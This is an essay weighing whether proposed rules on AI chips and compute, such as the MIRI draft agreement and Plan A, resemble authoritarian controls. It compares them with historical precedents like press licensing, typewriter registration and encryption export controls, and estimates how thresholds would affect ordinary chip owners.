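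Every state now has a prescription database, Vanderbilt law professor Robert Mikos says in KFF Health News' *Louisiana Reclassifies Drugs Used in Abortions as Controlled Dangerous Substances*. New Hampshire law let police see a patient's entries only with a court order based on probable cause. In 2018 the DEA demanded one patient's entries anyway, using an administrative subpoena, which the agency issues itself. The state refused, but the First Circuit sided with the DEA. The judges reasoned that the drug trade is closely regulated and pharmacies must already keep much the same records open for inspection, so patients can't reasonably expect the entries to be private. New Hampshire Public Radio reported that the New Hampshire Medical Society had called this the DEA's "most concerning argument".

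The court treated earlier regulation as a reason to give patients less protection. If judges reasoned the same way about cloud computing, a law requiring providers to keep records of their customers could also weaken the customers' claim to keep those records from the police.

The DEA used the same subpoena power on a far larger scale. It can issue these subpoenas without approval from a court or anyone else outside the agency (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *DOJ OIG Releases Report on the Drug Enforcement Administration's Use*, 2019). Blier (2019), in *A Message from the Deputy Inspector General*, described three DEA programs that used them to collect or exploit bulk data, such as telephone and purchase records. In two of the programs, the bulk data had no connection to specific investigations. One program gathered records of calls between the United States and countries the agency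 considered to have a "nexus to drugs", Engadget (2019) reported. The DEA ran it secretly for about two decades and stopped in 2013. Glasius and Michaelsen would call sustained secrecy about surveillance an authoritarian practice, and the legal authority in this case came from the statute that Alexander offers as a benign precedent.

Louisiana's legislature openly used drug regulation for a new purpose. Thomas Pressly, a state senator, introduced a bill against coerced abortion after his sister's husband secretly gave her abortion pills. Legislators later amended it to classify two abortion drugs, mifepristone and misoprostol, as controlled substances, according to KFF Health News' *Abortion Drug Law in Louisiana Heightens Hemorrhage Risk for Pregnant Patients*. The state put them in Schedule IV, the same class as Xanax. Fontenot (2024) told pharmacists in *Act 246 of the 2024 Louisiana Legislature*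 that from October 1, 2024 they would need a controlled-substance license to handle the two drugs and would have to report prescriptions for them to the state database. State police can search that database without a subpoena, according to the National Law Review.

Neither drug is addictive. Doctors also use both to treat miscarriages, and misoprostol can stop a hemorrhage after childbirth. Louisiana hospitals had to move misoprostol from bedside carts, where staff could reach it in under a minute, to locked cabinets, according to Kass and Chernoby's *Classifying Mifepristone, Misoprostol, and Methotrexate as Controlled Substances* (2026). One obstetrician reported that it then took almost ten minutes to get the drug for a patient who was bleeding. In a survey by the New Orleans health department, almost half the pharmacies in two parishes didn't stock misoprostol, and a third of those had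 stocked it before the law. Kass and Chernoby are physicians who oppose the law, and a survey and individual reports can't show how many patients were harmed. KFF's *Classifying Misoprostol and Mifepristone as Controlled Substances* suggests that some clinicians may also avoid the drugs to stay out of the state's records.

Louisiana's law isn't authoritarian in Glasius's sense. The legislature passed it in public, and in May 2025 a state judge allowed a constitutional challenge to go ahead. But legislators needed only an amendment to gain this much control over two drugs, because the licenses, storage rules and database already existed. A later legislature could use a register of AI chips in the same way, for instance by forbidding registered data centers to serve a kind of business it disliked.

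### Nuclear material and nuclear secrets

Nuclear rules are strict, but they apply directly to relatively few people. People who only use nuclear electricity never deal with the officials who enforce them. An American company needs a federal license to run a reactor or hold enriched uranium. In most other countries, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the government's accounts of its nuclear material.

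Nuclear inspections have expanded over time, mostly because earlier ones failed. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons program while it was subject to the International Atomic Energy Agency's ordinary checks. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. A compute agreement would face the same pressure to expand inspections the first time somebody hid a large cluster.

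Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nuclear arms treaties didn't lead to totalitarianism, but a rule can be authoritarian without doing that. Those treaties are also an odd precedent for rules on private companies, since they mostly limit what governments may do with their own weapons. America's domestic law on nuclear information is a closer comparison. It covers "Restricted Data", which includes all data on the design of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that under the government's theory, a private citizen's idea could be secret from the moment it occurred to him, even if nobody had classified or leaked the information.

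The government tested that theory against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building such a bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might save a medium-sized country some time. He acknowledged that he knew of no earlier case in which an American court had restrained a publication in this way.

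The judge justified his order by a "disparity of risk". A country can overthrow a dictator or repeal a bad law, he wrote, but nobody can correct a mistake that leads to thermonuclear war. Supporters of strict compute rules reason similarly when they weigh human extinction against a loss of liberty. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj argues that the loss of liberty could also be permanent, because tight control of the world's compute could produce an authoritarian society that nobody could ever remove.

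The ban on Morland's article lasted only months. Other publications printed the information, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Nuclear secrecy as a whole may have worked better, since only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, though the cost and difficulty of building one must be part of the reason. MIRI's draft agreement would restrict research, although ideas about training AI would be harder to contain because many more people work on them and anyone with enough chips can test them.

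Secrecy also protected officials from embarrassment. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to classify documents about experiments on people if the documents might turn the public against the Commission or lead to lawsuits. The public learned the full extent of these experiments only in the 1990s, after a journalist investigated and President Clinton appointed a committee to open the files. These officials sabotaged accountability inside a democracy, and they could do it easily because almost everything around them was already secret.

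Anyone reassured by the comparison with nuclear treaties also has to accept that nuclear enforcement has included the use of force. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that countries might have to attack one that insists on building superintelligence. They cite the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

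### Chemical plants

Chemical weapons are a better comparison than uranium in one respect, because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts such chemicals into three schedules, with the strictest rules for those that have hardly any peaceful use. International inspectors have made thousands of visits to commercial plants, where they compare stocks and production with what the country has declared, but they don't monitor who buys consumer products such as pens.

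American senators disliked having foreign inspectors enter private property. When they approved the treaty in 1997, they required officials to get a warrant whenever an owner refuses entry. Officials need only an administrative warrant from a magistrate for a routine visit to a declared plant, but they need a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection, which another country can demand if it suspects cheating.

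Other American conditions protect the government more than the owners. The president can refuse an inspection on grounds of national security, and inspectors can't send samples to laboratories abroad. Both make it harder for other countries to check that the United States is complying. Plan A is supposed to let the United States and China verify each other's conduct without having to trust each other, so similar exceptions would defeat much of its purpose.

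The best-known misuse of the Chemical Weapons Convention was a criminal prosecution, not an inspection. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, put irritant chemicals on the mailbox, car and door handle of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman got a minor burn on her thumb. The law that implements the convention defines a chemical weapon very broadly, and federal prosecutors used it to charge Bond. In 2014, after years of litigation, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress hadn't meant the law to cover a local assault like this. A compute law that defined "AI chip" or "dangerous training" loosely would make similar overreach by prosecutors more likely.

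Inspecting data centers would also be technically harder. A laboratory can analyze a sample from a tank to determine what a plant made. The same AI chip can train a model one day and answer homework questions the next, and a visitor can't see which it is doing.

### Banks

Bank rules cover far more people than the other three systems. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, American banks must identify their customers, report cash transactions above $10,000 and report suspicious activity. They cannot tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial institutions filed about 20.8 million reports of large cash transactions and 4.6 million suspicious activity reports.

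Alexander finds it bizarre that people accept all this and then object to secure data centers. He writes that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. He exaggerates, since American sanctions apply to people in Iran and to named people and companies, not to everyone of Iranian origin. He has a point about consistency, but a critic could accept it and conclude that the bank rules already go too far.

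Some evidence suggests that the reports are useful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated from a survey in a 2020 report that more than 72 percent of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies had used them in investigations between 2015 and 2018. But a detective who looks up a report may not need it to solve the case, and the survey couldn't show how much crime the reports prevent. The rules cost the smallest banks the office examined about 2 percent of their operating expenses, and the largest under 1 percent. The loss of privacy is even harder to measure than the benefit, because most people never learn that their bank reported them.

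The $10,000 threshold for cash reports has become stricter without anyone deciding that it should. In the early 1970s, $10,000 was about a year's income for a typical American family. Because prices and incomes have risen, it is now five or six weeks' income, and the rule covers many transactions that would originally have fallen below the threshold. A fixed compute threshold would also become stricter as chips get cheaper.

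The most direct abuse of banks as a point of control happened in Canada. In February 2022 the government invoked the Emergencies Act against truckers who were blockading roads and the center of Ottawa, and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved without a court order. Banks froze roughly 280 accounts. In January 2024 a federal court ruled that the government had acted unreasonably in invoking the Act, but by then the protests had been over for almost two years. The emergency order was separate from the ordinary reporting rules, but it worked quickly because banks already knew their customers and could cut them off. A cloud company subject to know-your-customer rules would be in the same position.

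American courts haven't given bank customers much privacy protection either. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional right to privacy in the records their bank keeps about them. Congress responded two years later with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which lets customers contest some government requests but exempts the reports banks file about suspicious activity.

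### Compute has far more uses than uranium

The main objection to the comparison is that compute is a general-purpose resource. thedavidsj writes that uranium in large quantities is useful only for bombs and electricity. A government can track it as far as the power station without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and thedavidsj sees no way to control them as tightly as the strictest proposals require without intruding on the privacy and freedom of all people and industries.

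This critic considers some export controls on AI chips justified, along with some know-your-customer rules, and claims to have played a leading role in advising the US government on the export controls. The critic also spent many months looking for a technical method that would detect only the dangerous uses of chips and preserve other users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

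The four precedents give this objection some support. Nuclear officials watch a few companies and laboratories, and chemical inspectors watch a larger number of plants. Drug regulators also keep records on millions of patients, and bank rules cover nearly everyone, because nearly everyone uses money. Regulators have ended up watching more people when a resource has more general uses, and compute may well become as general in its uses as money. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI "spans virtually every sector" and describe AI chips as a future currency of economic power, although they recommend protecting chips the way states protect uranium.

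Whoever rations a general-purpose resource also gains power over the people who need it, even without monitoring them. A utility that can't buy uranium can burn gas instead, but in an economy that runs on AI, a newspaper, university laboratory or political campaign that couldn't get compute might be unable to do its work. Past controls on printing presses and typewriters are therefore at least as relevant a comparison as the rules on drugs such as Xanax.

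Supporters reply that the rules would apply to a few factories and large buyers. Alexander thinks chip factories would be even easier to regulate than Xanax factories, because there are fewer of them and bigger companies own them. On this view, data centers would be regulated like power stations, with inspectors visiting the building but not monitoring the people who use its services. The comparison with banks would then be misleading, because anyone can launder money in small amounts, whereas training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity.

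This reply works well for some measures. A register of chip factories, or a requirement that Nvidia report its largest customers, would be much like nuclear licensing, and ordinary users could ignore it. The reply works less well for rules that restrict training but leave inference alone. An inspector enforcing a cap on training has to know what a data center's chips are doing, whereas nuclear inspectors don't need to know what anyone does with the electricity. If the unfinished monitoring equipment that Plan A relies on can recognize a large training run without revealing customers' data, the comparison with power stations still holds. If thedavidsj is right that no such equipment will work, governments would have to inspect customers' work, limit compute for every purpose or give up on the cap.

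Shut-off mechanisms have no close precedent in any of the four fields. The DEA can suspend a drug company's registration immediately if it finds an imminent danger to public health, and the company can challenge the suspension in court. But that power belongs to one agency acting under its own country's laws. No treaty lets the Chinese government remotely halt an American drug factory or close an American bank, so supporters of a joint shut-off mechanism have to defend it on its own merits.

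## When has control of information technology served authoritarian rule?

Supporters of compute rules usually compare AI chips with medicines, weapons or bank accounts, and seldom mention past government controls on printing, copying and encryption. England licensed printing presses, Romania registered typewriters, the Soviet Union locked photocopiers away, and the United States classified encryption software as a weapon. The first three governments used their controls to silence critics. The American controls were clumsy, and officials gave up most of them in 2000 under pressure from courts, Congress and business. Limits on publishing AI research have a lot in common with these precedents, whereas a register of large data centers has fairly little.

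### Printing presses in England

Charles II badly wanted the Licensing of the Press Act of 1662. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) reports that while a House of Commons committee was considering the bill, the king's secretary of state told members that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the recent civil war.

The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* controlled both printing presses and what they printed. According to its section headings, anyone who set up a press had to notify the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. The number of master printers had to fall to twenty and stay there, and when one died, the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London chose a successor. A newcomer could therefore be barred from printing without having done anything wrong. Each book needed its own license, and printers had to put their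 names on it and identify the author if an official asked. The Act banned "heretical seditious schismatical or offensive" books, as quoted in Free Speech History's *The Licensing of the Press Act*, and officials decided what was offensive.

Royal messengers with a warrant could search houses and seize unlicensed books. In October 1663 Roger L'Estrange, the king's new Surveyor of the Press, raided the printer John Twyn before dawn and found him printing a book that defended rebellion. Twyn refused to name the author. A court convicted him under a much older treason law, and he was hanged early the next year.

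The Act lapsed in 1679, but in 1680 the king banned unlicensed newsbooks by proclamation. His judges, whom he could dismiss, advised that he had the right to do this. Parliament revived the Act in 1685 and finally let it expire in 1695.

Censorship before publication ended largely because the government had tied it to an unpopular monopoly. In Deazley's account, free speech had little to do with Parliament's decision not to renew the Act. The philosopher John Locke advised Edward Clarke, the member of Parliament who presented the case against renewal. Locke mentioned the liberty to print, but he complained much more about the guild's monopoly on classical authors, whose works it printed badly and sold at high prices. The Commons likewise objected mainly to the restraint of trade. They added that the Act had failed in its purpose and that ordinary law could punish seditious writers.

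### Typewriters and photocopiers under communism

A Romanian decree required all citizens to register their typewriters with the police from April 28, 1983, with the stated aim of stopping people from typing anti-communist leaflets, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*. The police could refuse anyone with a criminal record, or anyone they considered a danger to public order or state security. Owners also had to explain each year why they needed a typewriter, according to Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014).

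An anonymous writer in The New York Review of Books reported in 1986 that owners had to bring their typewriters to the police station every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. The police checked because each typewriter leaves slightly different marks on paper. They kept a sample of each machine's type and could compare an anonymous leaflet with the samples to find out who owned the machine. The register therefore threatened the anonymity of everything people typed, even though it contained no private writing.

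A Romanian decree of July 1950 required owners of typewriters and copying machines to register them. The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), an intelligence report marked as unevaluated, describes registration as a first step toward confiscating machines from people the regime distrusted.

It is hard to tell how much the typewriter rules achieved by themselves. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* says that samizdat, the self-published literature of dissidents, was weaker in Romania than in other communist countries, and attributes this to the harshness of the political police. Poland also registered printing equipment, yet it had a huge underground press in the 1980s. A regulation in Dziennik Ustaw (1984), Poland's official gazette, lists photocopiers, spirit duplicators and even hand-operated screen printers.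 Some Romanians also evaded the rules. The parents of the poet Carmen Bugan, for example, typed leaflets on an unregistered typewriter they kept buried in the garden.

The decree was also one of a great many rules. The US Helsinki Commission, a government body that monitored human rights in Europe, reported in CSCE (1989) that Romanians had to break rules daily to feed their families, and that the police kept track of the violations. Officials can choose whom to punish when nearly everyone has broken some rule. A compute rule that many laboratories broke without noticing would give officials the same choice, even if the rule were precise.

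State institutions owned all the photocopiers in the Soviet Union. Offices of the KGB, the secret police, kept track of copiers and typewriters in workplaces, according to WordDisk's *First Department*. The scientist Vladimir Fridkin built the country's first copier in the 1950s, and his colleagues used it to copy articles from foreign journals. *Putin Can't Stop the Internet* recounts that a KGB officer came to remove it two years later, saying visitors might copy banned material, and that it ended up in pieces at a dump.

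*Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*, in The Christian Science Monitor, describes a Soviet newspaper office that kept six Xerox machines in a locked back room in 1987. Staff needed signed permission from an official who looked over the material first, though some got into the room after hours. Even in Hungary, which was politically milder, ordinary people in the early 1980s had access to fewer than a dozen photocopiers, all in national libraries, according to the magazine HVG.

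This scarcity made censorship much easier. Soviet dissidents mostly copied samizdat on typewriters with carbon paper, a few sheets at a time. According to the Wende Museum's *Samizdat and Surveillance*, the KGB treated creating, producing, distributing and possessing it as separate levels of crime. The KGB also raided workshops and imprisoned people. The government relaxed its controls on copiers in 1989 and abolished press censorship by law a year later, after Mikhail Gorbachev had loosened political control generally.

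### Encryption in the United States

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government put strong encryption on its Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a license from the State Department. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home. Companies such as Netscape made a version of their software with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. The weaker version used 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers at research institutes to try enough keys to break one message in eight days.

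U.S. officials treated posting software on the internet as a form of export. After Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad, federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the export controls didn't cover books.

The Clinton administration also wanted the police to be able to decrypt calls inside the country. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed for telephones. The chip had strong encryption with a built-in way for officials to get around it, called key escrow:

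1. Each chip had its own permanent key. The government split this key into two parts and gave one to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to an office in the Treasury.
2. Two phones agreed on a fresh key for each call. The chip then sent a copy of this key along with the call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key and accompanied by its serial number.
3. Police who intercepted the call could read the serial number and show the two offices their legal authority, such as a wiretap order. With both parts of the permanent key, they could recover the call's key and listen.

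Splitting the Clipper key protected callers against one corrupt official, but much less against a president, since both offices holding the parts belonged to the executive branch. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) suggests a similar design for AI chips, in which several parties could share cryptographic control of a "start switch" for risky training runs. Clipper's design suggests that who holds the parts matters at least as much as how many there are.

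The Clipper chip was voluntary for private buyers, and few wanted a phone whose encryption keys the government held. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, also found that users could get around the police access. The receiving chip used a code with only 65,536 possible values to check the data meant for the police, so a user could try false data until some of it passed, then make encrypted calls that the police couldn't read. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

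Some officials then tried to extend the export controls to Americans at home, and they came fairly close. In 1997 the director of the FBI asked Congress for guaranteed police access to encrypted messages, and a House committee approved a bill that would have banned domestic sales of encryption without such access. The full House never voted on that version.

Daniel Bernstein challenged the export controls in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, and in 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. Officials told him that he needed a license, as an arms dealer would. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that source code is speech, because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. The government appealed, and in May 1999, after the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing, a panel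 of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein, two to one. The majority objected that officials had nearly unlimited discretion to refuse a license, faced no firm deadline and didn't have to defend a refusal in court. The full court withdrew that opinion a few months later to rehear the case, so *Bernstein* never became binding appellate precedent.

New rules in January 2000 made the rehearing unnecessary. Companies could sell ordinary encryption products to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government. The lawsuit was only one reason for the change. Online commerce needed secure payments, and by then the controls were mostly hurting American companies, which were losing sales. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

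Even so, the new rules came eight years after Bernstein's first request, and some of the damage from the old rules remained. Many websites and browsers still supported the weak export-grade encryption in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick them into using it.

The security engineer Alec Muffett refers to this episode in a blog post that borrows Heim and colleagues' title, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*. He asks whether their proposals are a return to "ITAR and Cryptowars 1.0 thinking" (ITAR is the set of arms regulations that covered encryption). The comparison fits a ban on publishing training methods better than it fits rules on chips, because people can't copy chips the way they copy software.

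### How the AI proposals compare

The four historical controls differ in whom they applied to, whether they concerned what people expressed or what their machines could do, how much discretion officials had, and whether independent courts and newspapers could challenge those officials. The table adds three AI measures, two of them from the stricter proposals by MIRI and its leaders.

| Control | Whom it reaches | Content or capacity | Official discretion | Independent courts and press |
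|---|---|---|---|---|
| English press licensing | About twenty master printers, plus authors and booksellers | Both | Wide | Neither |
| Romanian typewriter decree | Every owner | Capacity, in order to control content | Wide | Neither |
| Soviet copier controls | State institutions, with private users shut out | Both | Almost unlimited | Neither |
| US encryption controls | Exporters, and anyone publishing code online | Capacity, though code is also speech | Wide | Both |
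| Register of large AI data centers | A few companies | Capacity | Little, if officials must register everyone who applies | Depends on the country |
| Eight-chip limit without monitoring | Any owner, though very few people have that many chips | Capacity | Little below the limit, potentially wide above it | Depends on the country and the international authority |
| Limits on publishing AI research | Individual researchers | Content | Wide, unless the law defines the banned topics narrowly | Depends on the country |

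A register of large data centers looks least like the authoritarian cases, but registering capacity can still be harmful. Romania's typewriter register also concerned capacity, and it helped the police because they could trace a page back to a machine. A list of buildings and chip totals doesn't allow that kind of tracing, but records of which customer ran which job would come much closer.

The eight-chip limit is harder to classify. In early 2024 Muffett predicted laws that would cap the computing power anyone may have at home, and Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a similar cap the following year. Heim and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing from the rules. Owners can at least check whether they are under the limit without consulting an official. If those above it need approval, however, much depends on whether an official can refuse them for being politically unreliable, as the Romanian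 police could.

Limits on publishing research resemble authoritarian controls on the first three features, because they apply to individuals, concern ideas, and require someone to judge whether a paper brings superintelligence closer. That judgment can be difficult, since a paper about making training more efficient might also help a hospital run a cheaper model. A narrow list of banned methods would leave less room for judgment than the word "offensive" did in 1662, but a list narrow enough to be predictable would miss new methods, which would put pressure on officials to broaden it.

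### Does the regime matter more than the rule?

One reading of this history is that hardware rules become tools of repression only under governments that are already repressive. Romania's typewriter register was frightening because the secret police and obedient courts enforced it. American officials also had wide discretion over encryption, but Zimmermann never faced charges, Bernstein could sue, and newspapers could ridicule the Clipper chip. This reading supports judging a data center register in California very differently from the same register in China. It is less reassuring about the stricter treaties, because they might leave an American company without recourse to an independent court.

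The other reading is that repressive governments inherit tools from earlier ones. England is the best example here. In 1637 the Star Chamber, a royal court, issued a strict press decree. Parliament, whose supporters had been censored under the crown, abolished the court in 1641 but began licensing books itself two years later. The republic that followed the king's execution put printers under its own executive, the Council of State, in an act reproduced by British History Online. The restored monarchy, whose supporters had been censored in turn, treated the republic's laws as void, yet its 1662 press act drew on both them and the 1637 decree.

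The Dutch population registers show a dictatorship taking over a tool that a democracy had built, something none of the four cases shows. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns recorded residents' religion for ordinary administrative purposes, and the German occupiers later used those records to find Jews.

The danger of a repressive government inheriting a tool of control depends partly on how long the tool takes to build. Romania didn't need an old register to create a new one, and a future authoritarian government wouldn't need one for AI chips either. If the AI Futures Project is right about how easily officials could find existing chips, such a government could draw up most of a register quickly. It couldn't quickly add a shut-off mechanism to millions of chips that lacked one. Installing that mechanism today would therefore give a repressive successor much more than keeping a list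 would.

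## Would most people be unaffected, and for how long?

Nobody could cross today's compute thresholds with a home computer, or even with a rack of AI chips that cost as much as a house. Rules limited to the largest training runs would therefore spare nearly everyone the paperwork, as supporters claim. But the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about three each year, and perhaps much faster. A permanent limit would eventually have to cover small machines too, unless governments slowed the research that makes AI more efficient.

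### What a small owner can compute

During training, an H100 rarely reaches its peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 40 percent of peak speed, the eight H100s that Yudkowsky and Soares would leave unmonitored could perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, does the arithmetic used in training at roughly a fifth of an H100's speed. At the same 40 percent of peak, it could perform about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year.

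| Size of training run | Time on eight H100s | Time on one top gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts under the MIRI draft) | 5 weeks | 4 years |
| 10^24 FLOP (upper limit under the MIRI draft) | 10 years | 400 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 100 years | 4,000 years |
| 10^26 FLOP (California and New York threshold) | 1,000 years | 40,000 years |

The times for the larger runs are underestimates, because small machines also run out of memory. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 takes up about 810 gigabytes of memory in its usual format, and training it requires several times more. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, and an RTX 5090 has 32.

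Few people own even eight of these chips. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page of the online supplement to their book, that nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. That works out to $30,000 each, less than Alexander's $40,000. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so eight H100s are one part in 2.5 million of the total. All 20 million, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would perform 10^26 FLOP in about three and a half hours.

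The existing laws apply to a few dozen models. About 30 known models had passed the European threshold by mid-2025. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP. There would be fewer companies than models, since one company often trains several.

A fixed threshold covers more models every year because AI companies keep spending more, but most people, including hobbyists, can expect to stay below it for a long time if legislators don't change it. If computing power gets 30 percent cheaper each year, as Alexander says, it would take about 19 years before the amount eight H100s cost today could buy enough chips to perform 10^26 FLOP in a year. By then, a threshold of 10^26 would also miss many models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

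### Who would notice stricter rules

University groups have little reason to worry about the existing thresholds. The researcher Matthew Barnett (2023) estimated in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that 10^24 FLOP cost around $1 million. At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million, more than any ordinary research group can spend.

The MIRI draft would affect universities much more. Approval and monitoring would begin at 10^22 FLOP, and a run of that size would cost about $10,000 at Barnett's price, well within a research grant. The draft, which appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would also have inspectors check that the run used only approved methods, perhaps from a whitelist. Academic computer scientists spend much of their time inventing new methods,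 so a university group could get permission to train a model but not to test its own ideas.

Scher and colleagues would make exceptions for safe, narrow uses of AI such as self-driving cars. Officials would have to decide what counts as narrow, which would sometimes be hard. ESM3, a model of proteins released in 2024, took slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Biologists use such models to design new proteins, and a regulator could reasonably see them as either a narrow scientific tool or a biological hazard.

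Plan A's supporters haven't settled many of the details that would determine how it affects small firms. Alexander's example of a chip buyer who would have to register is Google. It isn't clear whether a firm with one AI server in a back room would also have to register, or move the server to a licensed data center. Many small firms adapt an existing model to their own data, which is a form of training. Plan A's temporary halt on new training runs could stop them from doing this, unless inspectors can use their equipment to distinguish a small adjustment from a large run.

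A limit on compute could also be designed to help small developers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes a market for the computation used to run AI, mainly to cut emissions and make AI research more accessible. In such a market, the government issues a limited number of allowances, and anyone who uses less than their share can sell the rest, so an academic group with an efficient method could earn money from it. The benefit would depend on how officials hand out the allowances, because giving them to whoever used the most compute last year would mainly help the largest companies.

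The law would affect hobbyists if it counted gaming cards. Alexander is right that a device costing less than an H100 doesn't contain one, but about five top gaming cards match an H100 in raw speed. Some enthusiasts own several. They would need about forty to equal eight H100s, or eighty to reach the MIRI draft's limit of sixteen H100s. Nvidia also sells desktop cards for AI work that come closer to its data center chips. The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a technical body, so whether the law covered these owners would depend on a definition that the body could later revise.

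Cloud customers own no chips, so limits on ownership wouldn't apply to them directly. Their provider might ask who they are and whether they are training a model or only running one. People who just use chatbots would have no legal duties under any of the proposals, but both Plan A and the MIRI draft would cap capabilities, which would keep better models from them for years.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a low limit would hamper a few people with interesting projects. They think this harm is small by comparison, since "Erring too high means everyone dies." Readers who share their view of the danger will probably agree, but those who think the danger is remote have much less reason to accept the limit, even if it hampers few people.

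### Plan A's ban on new open-weight models

Plan A would stop the training of new open-weight models after 2030. These models are useful to people who own very little hardware. Anyone can download a small one and run it on a good laptop, and a company can run a larger one on its own servers without depending on an AI company's permission or prices. Scientists who study how models work also rely on them, because most leading developers let outsiders see only their models' answers.

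In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander calls a ban on new open-weight models a real loss of freedom but thinks the loss may be small. The latest open-weight models cost $100 million or more to train, and he doubts that companies will give away a leading model if it costs $10 billion in 2030. Nobody would search people's computers for old models, because the ban would work by stopping companies from making new ones.

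His point about cost is convincing for the most capable models but not for cheaper ones. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model as good as today's $100 million ones would cost a little over $1 million to train in 2030, even without cheaper chips. A charity or a group of universities could pay that. It is uncertain whether Plan A would stop them, because Alexander describes the ban both as covering all new open-weight models and as something governments would impose on "big companies". A ban that applied only to big companies would affect the public considerably less.

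Alexander also expects governments to restrict open-weight models even without Plan A. He reports that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable because it feared people would use it for hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after Anthropic promised more safeguards. Users could remove such safeguards from an open-weight model. He expected open-weight models to match Claude Fable within six to twelve months. Most of them come from a few Chinese companies whose government is increasingly skeptical.

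Plan A's requirement to publish algorithms is meant to make up for the loss by keeping many companies close to the leader. The AI Futures Project predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. A user refused by one company could try another. Alexander is less optimistic, because foreign companies already block American users when the US government demands it, and only technically skilled people are likely to get around the block. But he adds that those are the only people who run open-weight models anyway, so perhaps little would change.

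*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that people benefit from open-weight models even if they never download one. A medium-sized company can run a model on its own machines, and specialized providers can sell access to people who want more privacy than the large AI companies offer. The paper also compares open weights to strong encryption. If a reasonable number of ordinary people use encryption, officials can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to. When another participant in the discussion asked how likely open-weight models were to survive the coming years anyway, the paper's writer thought the chance was "pretty low" but saw no reason to stop defending them.

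A ban is likely anyway, which makes Plan A look less unusual but doesn't make the ban a good idea. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, said in the same discussion that the plan would still work fairly well without the ban. Another commenter replied that terrorists would then engineer pandemics. One of the plan's designers agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but suggested that better defenses built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. Kokotajlo doesn't think the agreement between the United States and China requires the ban, so the case for it depends mostly on how dangerous freely available models would be.

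### How quickly the necessary compute falls

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of k every year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26/k^t FLOP after t years. The requirement will fall to 10^23 FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in a year, after 3/log10(k) years.

| Yearly factor k | Years until eight H100s are enough | Years until one top gaming card is enough |
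|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
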